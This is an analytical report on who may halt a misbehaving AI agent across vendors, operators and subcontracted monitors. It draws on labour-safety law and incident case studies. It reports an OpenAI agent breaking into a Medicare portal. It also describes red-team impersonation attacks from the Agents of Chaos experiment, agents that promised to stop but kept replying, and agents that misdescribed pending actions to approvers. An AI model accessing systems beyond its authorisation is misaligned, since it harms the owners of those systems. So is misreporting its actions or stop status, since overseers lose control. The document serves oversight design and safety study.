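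OpenAI found the incident in a later review of billions of agent runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August. The company told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening.

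| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| The agency had the email but the portal was still online | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI had the ability and authority to stop its agent throughout, but nobody there was watching closely enough to do so. Services Australia had no control over the agent, but it had the ability and authority to take its own portal offline. Its executives did so on the day they confirmed the weakness, after discussing the effects. The agent had obtained its data long before then, and OpenAI reported no evidence of continuing access, so the shutdown served to prevent anyone else from getting in the same way.

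The known damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay mattered mainly because a hacker with worse intentions could have found the weakness while it was open. It stayed open for 88 days, and OpenAI had a record of it for 34 of them.

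The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email, because the agency had marked it as low-impact and reported it through the ordinary channels. The delay embarrassed the government, but nothing was still running, since the portal had been offline for four days by then.

The email address was a poor choice. A company whose own agent has broken into a government system should keep phoning until a person answers, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw in a public website may have no option but email. The parcel company's contact list is meant to avoid the same problem, but it covers only firms that know they are connected to the agent, and Services Australia had no reason to be on any list that OpenAI kept.

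OpenAI says it now discloses unauthorised access faster. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports October testimony to a parliamentary committee by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much better than 83 days, but the only evidence that the monitoring made the difference is OpenAI's own account.

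The Australian government has accepted the recommendations of an urgent review and will require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control. Its announcement set no time limit or penalty and did not define "out of control". A vendor could still be disputing whether a refund agent met that description after the refunds had stopped.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift was a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its vendor, Salesloft, connected it to those businesses' accounts on Salesforce, a platform for sales and customer records. In August 2025, hackers stole the tokens that Drift used for these connections and copied data from many of the accounts. Drift's access had to end even though the agent had not malfunctioned.

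Salesloft dated the copying to between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August it announced that it had detected a security problem in Drift. Working with Salesforce, it revoked the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce accounts, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. By Salesloft's dates, Drift was cut off twelve days after the copying began and two days after it ended.

Each customer could have disconnected Drift from its own Salesforce account and had the right to do so. But the hackers were using an app that the customer had approved, so their activity was easy to miss. Salesloft had authority over its own product, and Salesforce had authority over access to its platform, so together they could cut off every customer's connection without waiting for hundreds of businesses to read a warning.

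Even this broad stop did not cover the tokens that Drift held for other services. On 28 August Google reported that the hackers had used some of these on 9 August to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the tokens, eight days after the Salesforce connections had ended. On the same day Salesforce disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products as a precaution, and in early September Salesloft took all of Drift offline. With a list of everything Drift could reach, the firms could have revoked all the tokens on 20 August.

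Google's researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. The hackers searched the copied records for passwords and keys, which could have given them access to further systems. Those twelve days were therefore expensive, although none of the firms has published a total cost. Because of the precaution, businesses that used Salesloft's other products lost their Salesforce connection until 7 September.

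### Where the time went

In all four cases, the firms able to stop the agent or close its access were also entitled to do so, as far as their public accounts show. Most of the delay came before they knew anything was wrong, or before they told another firm that could have acted.

| Case | Who noticed | Who could act, and on what | From first known misuse to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic on its own runs, Irregular on the evaluation | about six months |
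| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its platform, OpenAI on the agents | a few days at most |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI on the agent, Services Australia on the portal | 88 days, until the portal went offline |
| Drift | Salesloft | Salesloft, Salesforce and each customer on Drift's access | 12 days for Salesforce accounts |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest of the four, and the only one in which the organisation under attack noticed the problem itself. Hugging Face monitored and controlled its own systems, so the warning did not have to pass between companies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to warn an agency it did not normally deal with, and 29 days passed before anyone sent an email. OpenAI has since introduced tools, such as Control Room, that shorten the time between deciding to stop an agent and stopping it, but the delays of weeks and months in these cases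 did not occur at that stage.

Lack of permission may be a problem more often than these cases suggest. The decisions to halt came from companies and senior officials, who could act without asking a client. A subcontracted employee who noticed something and waited for a manager would probably not appear in a company's public account, and might not appear in its records. Firms also have little reason to publish a dispute over who was allowed to stop an agent.

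## Whether subcontracted staff may stop the agent themselves

The night monitor may be the first to see that the refund agent is paying out too much, but has no authority to instruct the vendor or act on the parcel company's platform. The AI Act's rule on overseers' authority probably doesn't cover the refund agent, and computer-access law could be used against a monitor who closed an account without permission. Unless a contract or an internal rule lets the monitor halt the agent, they can only report the problem and wait.

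Hazardous industries have faced the same problem with contractors' workers, and their rules distinguish a right to refuse, a right to recommend, a right to stop and a duty to stop. A right to refuse lets a worker decline a task, but if the monitor refuses to work, the refund agent carries on unmonitored. A right to recommend lets the worker ask someone else to shut the operation down, which here starts the chain of telephone calls. A right to stop lets the worker order the shutdown or carry it out, so a monitor who has it can end the refunds within minutes. A duty to stop makes it a breach not to do so. It should work just as fast, but it also exposes the monitor to blame for missing the problem or misjudging it.

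### Refusing a task and recommending a shutdown

American law protects workers who refuse a task that puts their own lives in danger. In June 1974 an employee at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later a foreman told two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of the screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

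In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation protecting two workers who had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen they thought unsafe. The regulation applies only when a worker reasonably believes that a task carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and has too little time or opportunity to get help from the employer or from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The employer may not punish the worker for refusing, but the regulation doesn't require it to pay for the hours not worked, and the worker can't order it to repair the screen.

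The monitor sits at a desk and is in no danger, so this protection doesn't apply. It would fit the couriers better if the scheduling agent gave them fourteen-hour rounds, but a courier's refusal to drive wouldn't stop the agent from assigning the round to someone else. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* notes that some other laws OSHA administers may protect workers who refuse tasks they believe to be illegal. That protection would help a monitor whose manager told them to hide the bad refunds, but it wouldn't let them halt the agent.

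California's rule for oil refineries, in force since October 2017, adds a right to recommend. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm. Any employee may also recommend that the person running a unit shut it down partly or completely. Only that person, whom the rule calls the "qualified operator", has the authority to do it. (The term means a trained individual, not a company.)

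The division makes sense for a refinery, where shutting things down in the wrong order can create a new hazard. An outside pipefitter may recognise a leak without knowing which valve to close first. Perez uses the process plant as his example of a stop that has to follow a sequence.

Because a recommendation can be ignored, the rule requires the refinery to document every recommendation and every shutdown. An investigator can then find out who gave a warning and what happened next. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the refinery must answer written reports within thirty days. The state's proposed amendments of November 2025 leave the stop-work provisions unchanged. A monitor's recommendation at 02:10 needs an answer within minutes, but a record of it would be just as useful. The parcel company could then find out, for example, whether the monitor had warned the vendor on earlier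 nights.

### Stop-work authority offshore

Offshore oil and gas workers in US federal waters may themselves stop work that creates an imminent danger. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates them, introduced this "stop-work authority" in a rule entitled *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text is in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It gives all personnel, including contracted workers, the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop such work.

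The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work then ensures that it stops in an orderly and safe way, so the person who gives the order needs to recognise the danger but doesn't need to know how to shut down the equipment.

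One person holds a second role, "ultimate work authority", and makes the final decisions about operations on the facility. Work can resume only when that person determines that there is no imminent danger, and someone must record the decision in writing. Everybody must know who holds the role at all times, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, such as a drilling rig attached to a platform, one person must hold the role for the whole operation. This arrangement limits the harm from a needless stop, which lasts only until that person has checked for danger.

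| Rule | Refuse a task | Recommend a shutdown | Order a stop | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation in Whirlpool | yes, if the worker's own life is at risk | not covered | no | no |
| California refinery rule | yes, including contractors' employees | yes, including contractors' employees | only the trained person in charge of the unit | written procedures must say when an emergency shutdown is required |
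| US offshore rule | yes, including contracted workers | not needed | yes, including contracted workers | the rule describes stopping as a responsibility as well as a right |

The offshore rule comes closest to what the parcel company needs, but the company would have to change the threshold, because a €48,000 loss involves no deaths or coastal damage. A contract can set a different trigger, such as the fifty refunds in fifteen minutes proposed earlier.

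### Divided command on Deepwater Horizon

BSEE wrote its rule after the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010, which killed eleven people. BP was the well's designated operator, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton was another contractor. All three already had stop-work programmes, but EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that the official investigation found no evidence that the rig crew knew of the multiple anomalies. Staff who each see only part of a problem can make little use of a right to stop work.

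Command was also unclear, because Transocean had divided it between two of its own managers. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the master (the ship's captain) was in charge when it moved or in an emergency. Professional Mariner quotes the Coast Guard's finding that authority did not pass to the master immediately when the explosions began. The master asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well, which would have cut off the fuel for the fire.

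The request for permission probably made little difference. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that a supervisor on the bridge had already tried to disconnect the rig by the time the master had permission, and that the signal never left the control panel. But *Professional Mariner* suggests that the confusion may have delayed an attempt earlier in the emergency.

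This split was inside one contractor, so it doesn't prove that having several firms on the rig caused the delay. BP also had a representative on board, known as the company man. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the chairman of the investigation compared the operation to a "three legged stool" of installation manager, master and company man. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports that the chairman asked Paul Johnson, who supervised the drilling for Transocean from land, whether it was clear who had been in charge. "I'm not sure," Johnson replied, adding that the explosion had cut off communications.

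The gas alarms are a closer parallel to the night monitor. When several of them went off, the bridge crew could have shut down the engines by hand, but nobody did. The Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedures on when to do so. It thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The parcel company could make the same mistake if it gives the monitor a stop button without specifying how many refunds justify using it.

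### What deters workers from stopping

Nobody has a reliable count of how often workers use stop-work authority. The offshore rule requires companies to document training and each decision to resume work, but it doesn't expressly require them to record who stopped the work or who considered stopping it but didn't. Accounts of individual accidents are more informative about what deters people from stopping work.

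Cost is one deterrent to stopping an agent. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a BP contractor suggested an extra cleaning run in the well. John Guide, BP's wells team leader, replied that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed," according to EHS Today. A precaution that works can look like a waste of money because nothing happens. The monitor has the same problem after halting an agent at ten refunds, because nobody will see the other 1,190 refunds that the halt prevented.

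Workers also fear the consequences. The presidential commission on the oil spill described a survey of the rig's crew, taken the month before the explosion, in which 46% felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. At Whirlpool, Deemer and Cornwell asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA. He gave them the details but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Official permission to speak up had not removed the fear in either workplace.

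False alarms are a more ordinary cause. Transocean's crew routinely set some gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms wouldn't wake people. A monitor who sees thirty false warnings a night will learn to ignore them. The presence of senior managers can also keep people from acting. BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig that evening, and gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* quotes the Coast Guard's view that their presence may explain why the crew didn't sound the general alarm. This is less likely to affect a night monitor, since executives are unlikely to be visiting at 02:00.

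### Whether a remote monitor knows enough

A worker on a rig can smell gas and hear equipment fail, but the night monitor is hundreds of kilometres from the depots and may see only a rising number on a dashboard, which could mean a fire. A reasonable objection is that people with so little context shouldn't be able to shut down another company's service. Perez warns about needless stops even for escalators, since pressing the red button can injure riders.

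How sure the monitor must be that the refunds are wrong depends on what a needless halt would cost. Suppose each genuine refund delayed until morning costs the parcel company €2 in complaints and phone calls. A halt from 02:00 to 08:00 would delay 1,200 refunds, so a needless halt would cost €2,400. Letting the agent run would cost €48,000 if the refunds are all wrong and the company can't recover the money. If p is the probability that they are wrong, halting is cheaper when p × €48,000 is greater than (1 − p) × €2,400, or when p is above about 5%. If each delayed refund costs €10 instead, the threshold rises to 20%. Either way, the monitor doesn't have to think a fault is the more likely explanation.

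The balance of risks is different for the agent that schedules couriers. If a monitor shuts it down at 05:00 and the rounds turn out to be fine, the couriers may have no work to start at 06:00 and thousands of parcels may arrive late. California's division of powers suits that agent better. The monitor could recommend a complete shutdown to someone who knows the delivery network, but could only take a safer step themselves, such as going back to yesterday's rounds.

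The monitor should also be able to see the refund policy and any incidents the depots have reported, which would often settle the question of the fire in a minute. If the subcontractor's staff can't see customers' records for privacy reasons, a list of amounts, times and depots would probably be enough.

### Agents that obey impostors

If a monitor can stop the agent by telling it to stop, so can someone pretending to be the monitor. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. The stranger mentioned earlier, who shut down an agent by changing his display name, was taking part in this experiment.

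The trick failed the first time. The impostor used the false name in a channel where the agent had already refused his requests, and the agent detected that the account's permanent user number didn't match the owner's. He then opened a new private channel. There the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or to the mismatch it had found, and it accepted the name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user number in the agent's standing instructions, but they note that this works only on Discord. An agent that also takes messages by email and telephone would need a separate check for each.

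An agent's own checks don't necessarily help either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, describes two more cases from the experiment. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email but then tried to verify their owner by asking the Discord account that might have been compromised. In the other, an agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it.

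Another researcher, who impersonated no one, got an agent to agree to leave a server. The agent had published the researcher's name without consent, and the researcher rejected each remedy it offered and demanded more before eventually telling it to leave. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but replied whenever someone new wrote to it, so an agent's promise to stop is poor evidence that it has stopped. After more than an hour, this agent's owner reversed all of this with one message.

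The experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often, and newer models may be harder to fool. Its agents also had far more freedom than a refund agent should have. But a refund agent talks to strangers all night, and some may claim to be the vendor's engineer. The monitor should give any stop order to the platform, which can check who is asking and suspend the agent's permission whether or not the agent complies. It is safest if the agent itself accepts no stop orders at all.

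### Emergency access for the night monitor

Emergency access is a normally locked permission that staff can use in an emergency, with a review after every use. IT departments often call it "break-glass" access, after the glass on a fire alarm. The parcel company could give each monitor a personal account on its platform whose only power is to suspend the refund agent's permission to pay.

At 02:03 the monitor signs in with a password and a physical security key, selects the agent and types a reason. The platform checks the password and key, grants the monitor a fifteen-minute permission to halt the agent, and suspends the refunds. It also alerts the parcel company's duty manager and the vendor's engineer, and records who acted and when. The duty manager reviews the halt the next day. Nobody approves it in advance, because that would bring back the delay.

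The monitor's screen also has to be trustworthy. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites reports of agents that misdescribed a pending action to the person approving it, and of products that executed a different action from the one approved. This is another reason for the screen to draw on the payment records. The platform should also confirm which permission it has suspended.

Someone who stole a monitor's password and key could halt refunds, but couldn't pay any, read customers' records or restart the agent. That would be a nuisance until the duty manager saw the alert. A password that the whole night shift shares would be riskier, because the record wouldn't show who had used it and former workers might still know it. The subcontractor should tell the parcel company when a monitor leaves, so the company can close the account the same day. On nights when the sign-in system is down, the monitor can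 phone the vendor's engineer instead.

Authentication proves only who gave the order. A genuine monitor can still be wrong about the depot fire, and the subcontractor's policies may forbid its staff to use an account issued by another company.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", developed the idea further in a 2019 paper on what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the criticism fell on people whose machines had given them confusing information.

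Stop-work authority can make this worse for the night monitor. Once the monitor is allowed to halt the agent, a manager can ask why they didn't. The official report on Deepwater Horizon lists the rig crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). Yet the investigators had no evidence that the crew knew about all the warning signs. But the report also concluded that BP, as the designated operator, was "ultimately responsible" for safe operations, and that Transocean and Halliburton had also fallen short, according to PBS.

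Norway has a fairer rule for individuals. According to the CSB (2016), the US board that investigates chemical accidents, Norwegian offshore guidance holds people responsible only for tasks over which they have control and the authority to give instructions. The operator must still ensure that everyone working for it follows the safety rules. Under this rule, the person monitoring the refund agent wouldn't answer for losses if the button failed or the dashboard left out the information that would have revealed the fault.

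The same principle suggests that the monitor should have to halt the agent only when it reaches a clear threshold, and only if they have been trained and the stop button has worked in a drill. Below the threshold, they should be free to halt it but shouldn't be blamed for waiting. If the agent pays forty-nine bad refunds in fifteen minutes, the parcel company has lost €1,960 and should consider lowering the limit, but it shouldn't discipline the monitor.

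### Protection from retaliation

A vendor can easily punish subcontracted staff without dismissing them. If a monitor on the night shift halts the agent needlessly, the vendor can ask the subcontractor to put someone else on that shift, and the subcontractor may agree in order to keep its client. The monitor then loses the shift without anyone having to give a reason.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people in this position if they report a breach of the law. It expressly covers those who work under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It prohibits dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and other reprisals. If someone is disadvantaged after reporting, whoever disadvantaged them has to prove there was another reason. The protection can extend to the firm the person works for, which could matter if the vendor cancelled the monitoring contract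 in retaliation.

However, the report has to concern certain areas of EU law, such as data protection, consumer protection, product safety or, since August 2026, the AI Act. Overpaying customers breaks none of these laws. A monitor who reported that the agent was sending customers' bank details to strangers would probably have protection, while one who reported 200 mistaken refunds might have none. The directive also requires companies with at least fifty workers to set up a channel for reports from their own workers, but lets them choose whether a subcontractor's workers can use it too. The parcel company should let them, since the monitor's only other route inside the chain may be the manager who told them not to stop the agent.

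California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects far fewer people. Its whistleblower provisions cover only those employees of the models' developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's requirements for developers. A safety engineer at the laboratory behind the refund agent might qualify, but the night monitor doesn't, and neither do the vendor's staff unless the vendor trains such models itself. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and subcontractors who worked on these risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

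Both laws protect someone who reports a problem, but neither gives the monitor a right to halt the agent or clearly protects a monitor who does. A monitor in Europe who halted the agent and then reported a data breach could be protected for the report and still be disciplined for the halt.

The parcel company, the vendor and the subcontractor can close this gap by agreeing in the direct undertaking not to discipline or replace a monitor for halting the agent in good faith, even if the refunds prove genuine. The vendor would also give written reasons whenever it asked for a different monitor, and the parcel company would see them, so the vendor would need a good explanation for a request made two days after a halt.

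## Whether the operator's safety authority should override the contractor's policies

A promise not to punish monitors helps only if the firms have signed it. The subcontractor and the vendor may each have rules that keep the night monitor from halting the refund agent. The parcel company's order to halt can conflict with these rules in several ways.

One conflict is over access. The parcel company has given the monitor an emergency account that can halt refunds, but the subcontractor's security policy forbids its staff to use accounts issued by other companies. When the parcel company's duty manager calls at 02:10, the monitor cannot sign in without breaking the policy.

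The operator's safety authority and the contractor's policies can also conflict over who may give instructions. Suppose a monitor has a working stop button, but the contractor's employment policy lets only the monitor's manager give them instructions, and that manager isn't answering the phone.

The parcel company may also object to a particular worker. Suppose a monitor uses a spare credential to reconnect the agent after it has been halted, and the company wants that person to stop working on its agent. The subcontractor's disciplinary policy promises every employee a hearing before any such change.

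Firms with dangerous machinery have long had to reconcile two sets of safety rules. The D.C. Circuit (1998), a federal appeals court, described a contractor called DCS whose employees cleaned machines in another company's plant. DCS had its own lockout policy, a procedure for cutting power to machines before anyone works on them, and its contract also bound it to follow the plant owner's. Similarly, the parcel company can't rewrite the subcontractor's staff handbook, but the subcontractor can agree by contract that a halt order overrides it. They need to agree on this before the agent goes live, so that the monitor doesn't have to work out at 02:10 which document prevails.

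The case for giving the parcel company an override rests on four premises.

1. The operator answers for the harm that an agent does on its platform.
2. Authority to stop the agent should lie with whoever answers for the harm and can act in time.
3. Delay costs more than needless stops.
4. The override governs the agent and leaves employment alone.

### Harm on the platform and harm elsewhere

Customers hold a company responsible for what its agent does, as happened with Air Canada's chatbot. Workplace safety law offers a partial analogy. Where several employers share a site, OSHA can cite a firm that creates a hazard even if only other firms' employees are exposed to it. In one of OSHA's examples, a host company left drums uncovered and exposed another firm's workers to an air contaminant above the legal limit. OSHA can cite the host because it could have prevented the exposure by covering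 the drums. The parcel company is in a similar position because it gave the agent permission to pay refunds and can withdraw that permission. But OSHA's rules protect workers, whereas the refund agent puts only money at risk.

The parcel company isn't responsible for the vendor's other clients, though, and access limits protect them. Suppose the subcontractor watches the vendor's agents at twelve businesses from one dashboard. Its monitoring staff can view the dashboard but can't change anything, because otherwise a thief with one stolen password could interfere with all twelve agents. If the duty manager could demand an administrator's password, the parcel company would be putting the other eleven firms' systems at risk. By the argument's own reasoning, the company has no authority to take that risk.

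This is a good objection to handing over general access, but a weak one to the emergency account, because a thief couldn't use that account to reach another client. The subcontractor may still not want its staff signing in to outside systems from its computers, so the parcel company could supply a separate tablet.

When the agent can be stopped only through the vendor's shared dashboard, the order should go to the vendor's engineer, who already has access. If stopping the agent means shutting down a program that serves all twelve clients, the vendor should make the final decision, because a needless stop would mostly harm businesses other than the parcel company.

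### The vendor's knowledge and the operator's motives

The vendor may know more than the parcel company about what the agent is doing. For example, its engineer may know that the agent paid no refunds during yesterday's outage and is now working through 900 valid claims, while the duty manager sees only a sudden rise in refunds. If the manager's order prevails, the less informed person makes the decision.

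A manager with an override can still listen to the contractor's engineer. If the engineer answers at 02:12 and explains the backlog, the manager has a good reason not to halt the agent. If the engineer says only that the team is looking into it, the manager hasn't learned whether the refunds are due. With a veto, the engineer could keep the agent running in either case.

Morgan Lewis notes that vendors may prefer to divide regulatory compliance obligations according to who controls the relevant process, such as the training data, the deployment environment or the end use. If the same principle applied to stopping an agent, the vendor would remain in charge of how its program works, and the parcel company would remain in charge of whether refunds go out in its name.

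The vendor's knowledge can still be useful after a halt. Morgan Lewis also describes "shadow-mode operation", in which an AI runs alongside the live system without influencing its decisions. The halted agent could keep proposing refunds, which would not be paid, and the engineer could check them against the 900 claims.

The parcel company might also use safety as a pretext. Suppose it is developing its own refund agent and halts the vendor's agent three times in the month before the contract is up for renewal, citing an unusual number of refunds each time. The vendor's agent then looks unreliable just as the parcel company is choosing between the two. An operator can easily have a competing product. Amazon, which sued to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site, has its own shopping assistant, although that doesn't show that its stated concerns were insincere.

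Refusing the parcel company an override would do little to prevent such abuse, because the company already controls the agent's account and can suspend it. A record of each halt would protect the vendor better. The contract terms proposed earlier save time at night by letting the company halt refunds without giving a reason. They could still require it to send the vendor an explanation the next day, with the payment records that prompted the halt. An auditor acceptable to both firms could then check whether the company applied the same limits to its own agent. If that agent paid as many refunds on the same night and kept running, safety probably wasn't the reason for the halt.

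### How sure to be before halting the agent

Delay does more harm than a needless stop for some agents and less for others. Which is worse depends on three quantities: the probability p that the agent is faulty; the avoidable loss L, which is the harm an immediate halt would prevent if the agent is faulty; and the harm C that a needless stop would cause.

As in the earlier comparison, halting is cheaper when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected cost of a needless halt:

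p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (L + C) > C. The monitor should therefore halt the agent when

**p > C / (L + C)**

In the refund example, L is the €7,600 that a direct stop saves over an hour of telephone calls. Suppose a needless halt costs €1,500, made up of about €400 in complaints about late refunds and €1,100 for an engineer to check interrupted payments and bring the agent back. The threshold is €1,500 / €9,100, or about 16%. (The 5% in the earlier example compared a halt until morning with no halt at all, and left out the engineer.)

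Past alerts are the best guide to p. If three of the last ten alerts like this one were real faults, p is about 30%. Waiting on all ten would have cost €22,800 in avoidable losses, while halting on all ten would have cost €10,500, even though seven of the halts would have been needless.

The threshold rises if the company can undo some of the damage. If it can recover half the money from customers, L falls to €3,800 and the threshold becomes 28%. The threshold also rises if the vendor answers quickly. If an engineer reliably settles the matter ten minutes after the monitor detects a possible fault, halting at three minutes saves only €933. A needless halt still costs about €1,150, mostly for the engineer's later work, so the threshold becomes 55%. A vendor that answers this quickly, unlike one that takes an hour, can fairly expect a call before the halt unless a fault is more likely than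 not.

The firms should do this arithmetic in advance, not at 02:10, and turn the result into a trigger, such as the contract terms' threshold of fifty refunds in fifteen minutes.

The formula also works only if whoever decides counts both costs. A vendor that pays the engineer but isn't liable for the refunds always saves money by waiting. The parcel company bears the whole avoidable loss but only €400 of the cost of a needless halt, so if it counted only its own costs, it would halt at about 5%, which is too soon.

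The parcel company's bias does less damage than the vendor's. Its worst mistake is to halt the agent when p is just above 5%, and the two firms together then lose about €1,050 more on average than if it had waited. If the vendor insists on waiting when the agent is certainly faulty, the two firms lose €7,600. This difference is a better reason to prefer the parcel company's judgment than any assumption that it knows more.

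### An agent that schedules hospital care

Halting the refund agent needlessly mostly causes inconvenience, but stopping an agent abruptly can do much more harm. Perez distinguishes the simple stop of an escalator, the sequenced shutdown of a process plant, the networked stop of a railway and the distributed stop of AI agents, and he says that a real case may combine several. The refund agent is somewhat like the escalator. An agent that schedules hospital care is more like the railway, because a change in one place affects many others.

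Suppose a hospital buys an agent from the same vendor to assign nurses to wards and patients to treatment slots, and the same subcontractor monitors it. At 07:30 the subcontractor sees the agent moving dialysis patients to later slots. The agent may be faulty, or it may be making room for people injured in a motorway crash.

The formula works with any unit that suits both L and C. Money is the wrong unit here, but the hospital could count urgent treatments that patients receive late. Suppose a faulty agent would delay four treatments during an hour's wait, while shutting down a working agent with nothing to replace it would delay twelve, because nurses and patients would no longer know where to go. The threshold is then 12 / (4 + 12), or 75%, so the monitor should be fairly sure of a fault before shutting the agent down.

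If ward staff can fall back on a saved schedule, a needless shutdown might delay only one urgent treatment, which would lower the threshold to 20%. The monitor could also freeze the schedule, which blocks changes but leaves existing assignments in place. Suppose a freeze would prevent three of the four delays caused by a faulty agent, and one in four needless freezes would delay an urgent treatment.

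| Agent and type of stop | L | C | Halt if a fault is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, halt to refunds | €7,600 | €1,500 | 16% |
| Hospital agent, shutdown without a fallback | 4 treatments | 12 treatments | 75% |
| Hospital agent, shutdown with a saved schedule | 4 treatments | 1 treatment | 20% |
| Hospital agent, freeze on new changes | 3 treatments | 0.25 treatments | 8% |

The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would also have to weigh a late dialysis session against a late scan. But the range from 8% to 75% comes entirely from how the agent is stopped and how the hospital has prepared for it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells password and access controls, told ITPro that when a model is suspended, organisations must keep whatever depends on it working, and that they should treat planning for this as "an operational imperative in its own right".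 The hospital may benefit more from keeping a current copy of the schedule on every ward than from adding a second monitor.

Time of day also matters because a bad schedule does most of its harm when people follow it, whereas a bad refund costs money as soon as the agent pays it. At 02:10, with the first treatments due at 08:00, waiting an hour may do almost no harm, so the monitor has time to ring the nurse in charge, but by 07:30 there is no time to wait.

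The hospital should therefore divide its own authority. The remote monitor may freeze the schedule on suspicion. Only someone who knows the wards, such as the nurse in charge, may order a complete shutdown, preferably after asking the vendor whether the agent's tasks have to stop in a particular sequence. The vendor still cannot veto the shutdown, because it doesn't know which patients can wait.

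### Giving orders to another firm's staff

When a client orders a monitor to halt the agent, it is instructing someone who works for another firm. If the client controls that firm's workers closely enough, it can become their joint employer and share some of the employer's legal duties towards them. A rule that only a monitor's own manager may give instructions can therefore protect the client as well as the contractor. The law differs between countries, but if the subcontractor employs its night shift in the United States, two federal tests matter most.

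The first, set out in the National Labor Relations Board's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026), decides whether a firm must bargain with a union that represents another firm's workers. The document took effect on 27 February and restored the text of a 2020 rule after a Texas court had struck down that rule's replacement. A client becomes a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over the workers' pay, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision or direction.

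Under this rule, a client may give limited and routine instructions about what work to do, and where and when, without supervising the workers. Telling them how to do it, such as by talking the monitor through each screen every night, counts as supervision, and the rule has no general exception for safety. "Halt the refunds now" is an instruction about what to do and when. Even if a union argued that an emergency order isn't routine, two halt orders a year probably wouldn't have the regular or continuous effect that the board also requires.

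The second test covers minimum wages and overtime, and under it a joint employer can be liable for everything the worker is owed for the week. The Department of Labor's *Joint Employer Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) proposes four main factors: who hires and fires the worker, who substantially controls their schedule or conditions, who sets their pay, and who keeps their employment records.

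Under this proposal, a client may require a contractor to meet standards that protect the health or safety of its employees or the public, and may monitor and enforce those standards, without making joint employment more or less likely. The hospital could rely on this provision when it halts a dangerous agent. The parcel company is protecting money, so it would have to rely on a similar provision for quality standards. Both provisions cover terms that the client enforces against the contractor, which is a reason to put the halt duty in the contract instead of leaving the duty manager to improvise.

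In its first guidance on joint employment, from 1939, the department treated two companies as joint employers if they arranged to employ one watchman to guard both their properties each night. The night monitor's work is similar, but the parcel company is in a different position as long as the subcontractor alone hires, pays and schedules the monitor.

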